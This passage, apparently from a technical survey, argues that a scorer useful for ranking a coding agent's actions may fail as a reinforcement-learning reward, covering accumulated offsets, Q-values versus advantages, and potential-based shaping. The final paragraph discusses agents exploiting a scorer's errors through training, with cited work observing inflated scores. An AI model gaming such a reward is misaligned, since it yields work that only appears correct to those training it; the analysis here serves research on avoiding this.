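A gain from run-time selection is evidence that a scorer ranks one agent's proposed actions usefully. It is weak evidence that the same scores would work as rewards, because errors that don't change the ranking can still add up in the return. For example, if a scorer ranks every pair of actions correctly, adding 0.1 to all its scores doesn't change the agent's choices. If the scores are used as rewards, the same change adds 10 to the return of a failed attempt with 100 actions but only 1 to that of a correct fix with ten.

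A score that works for choosing actions may not work as a training reward, even if its values are exact. Q^π and the advantage A^π rank the actions in a state identically because they differ only by V^π(s), which is the same for every action. But *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that using any policy's advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policy, whereas using Q^π can change it. Similarly, two learned scorers of finished attempts in *SWE-RM* improved selection about equally but had very different effects on training.

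A model that ranks actions poorly may still be harmless in training. For example, if it gives every candidate action in a state the same score, it can't choose between them, but the score depends only on the state, so a developer could use it as a potential without changing the optimal policy. SWE-Shepherd's result therefore doesn't show whether its scores could help in reinforcement learning, which Dihan and Khan leave to future work.

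Training also gives an agent far more opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors than ranking does. A ranker chooses among a few proposals from a fixed model, so an overrated action that the agent rarely proposes does little damage. Reinforcement learning can make that action more likely with every update. Zainullina and colleagues saw inflated scores even with a handful of candidates, and they suggest repeatedly retraining the scorer on the misleading attempts that get selected.
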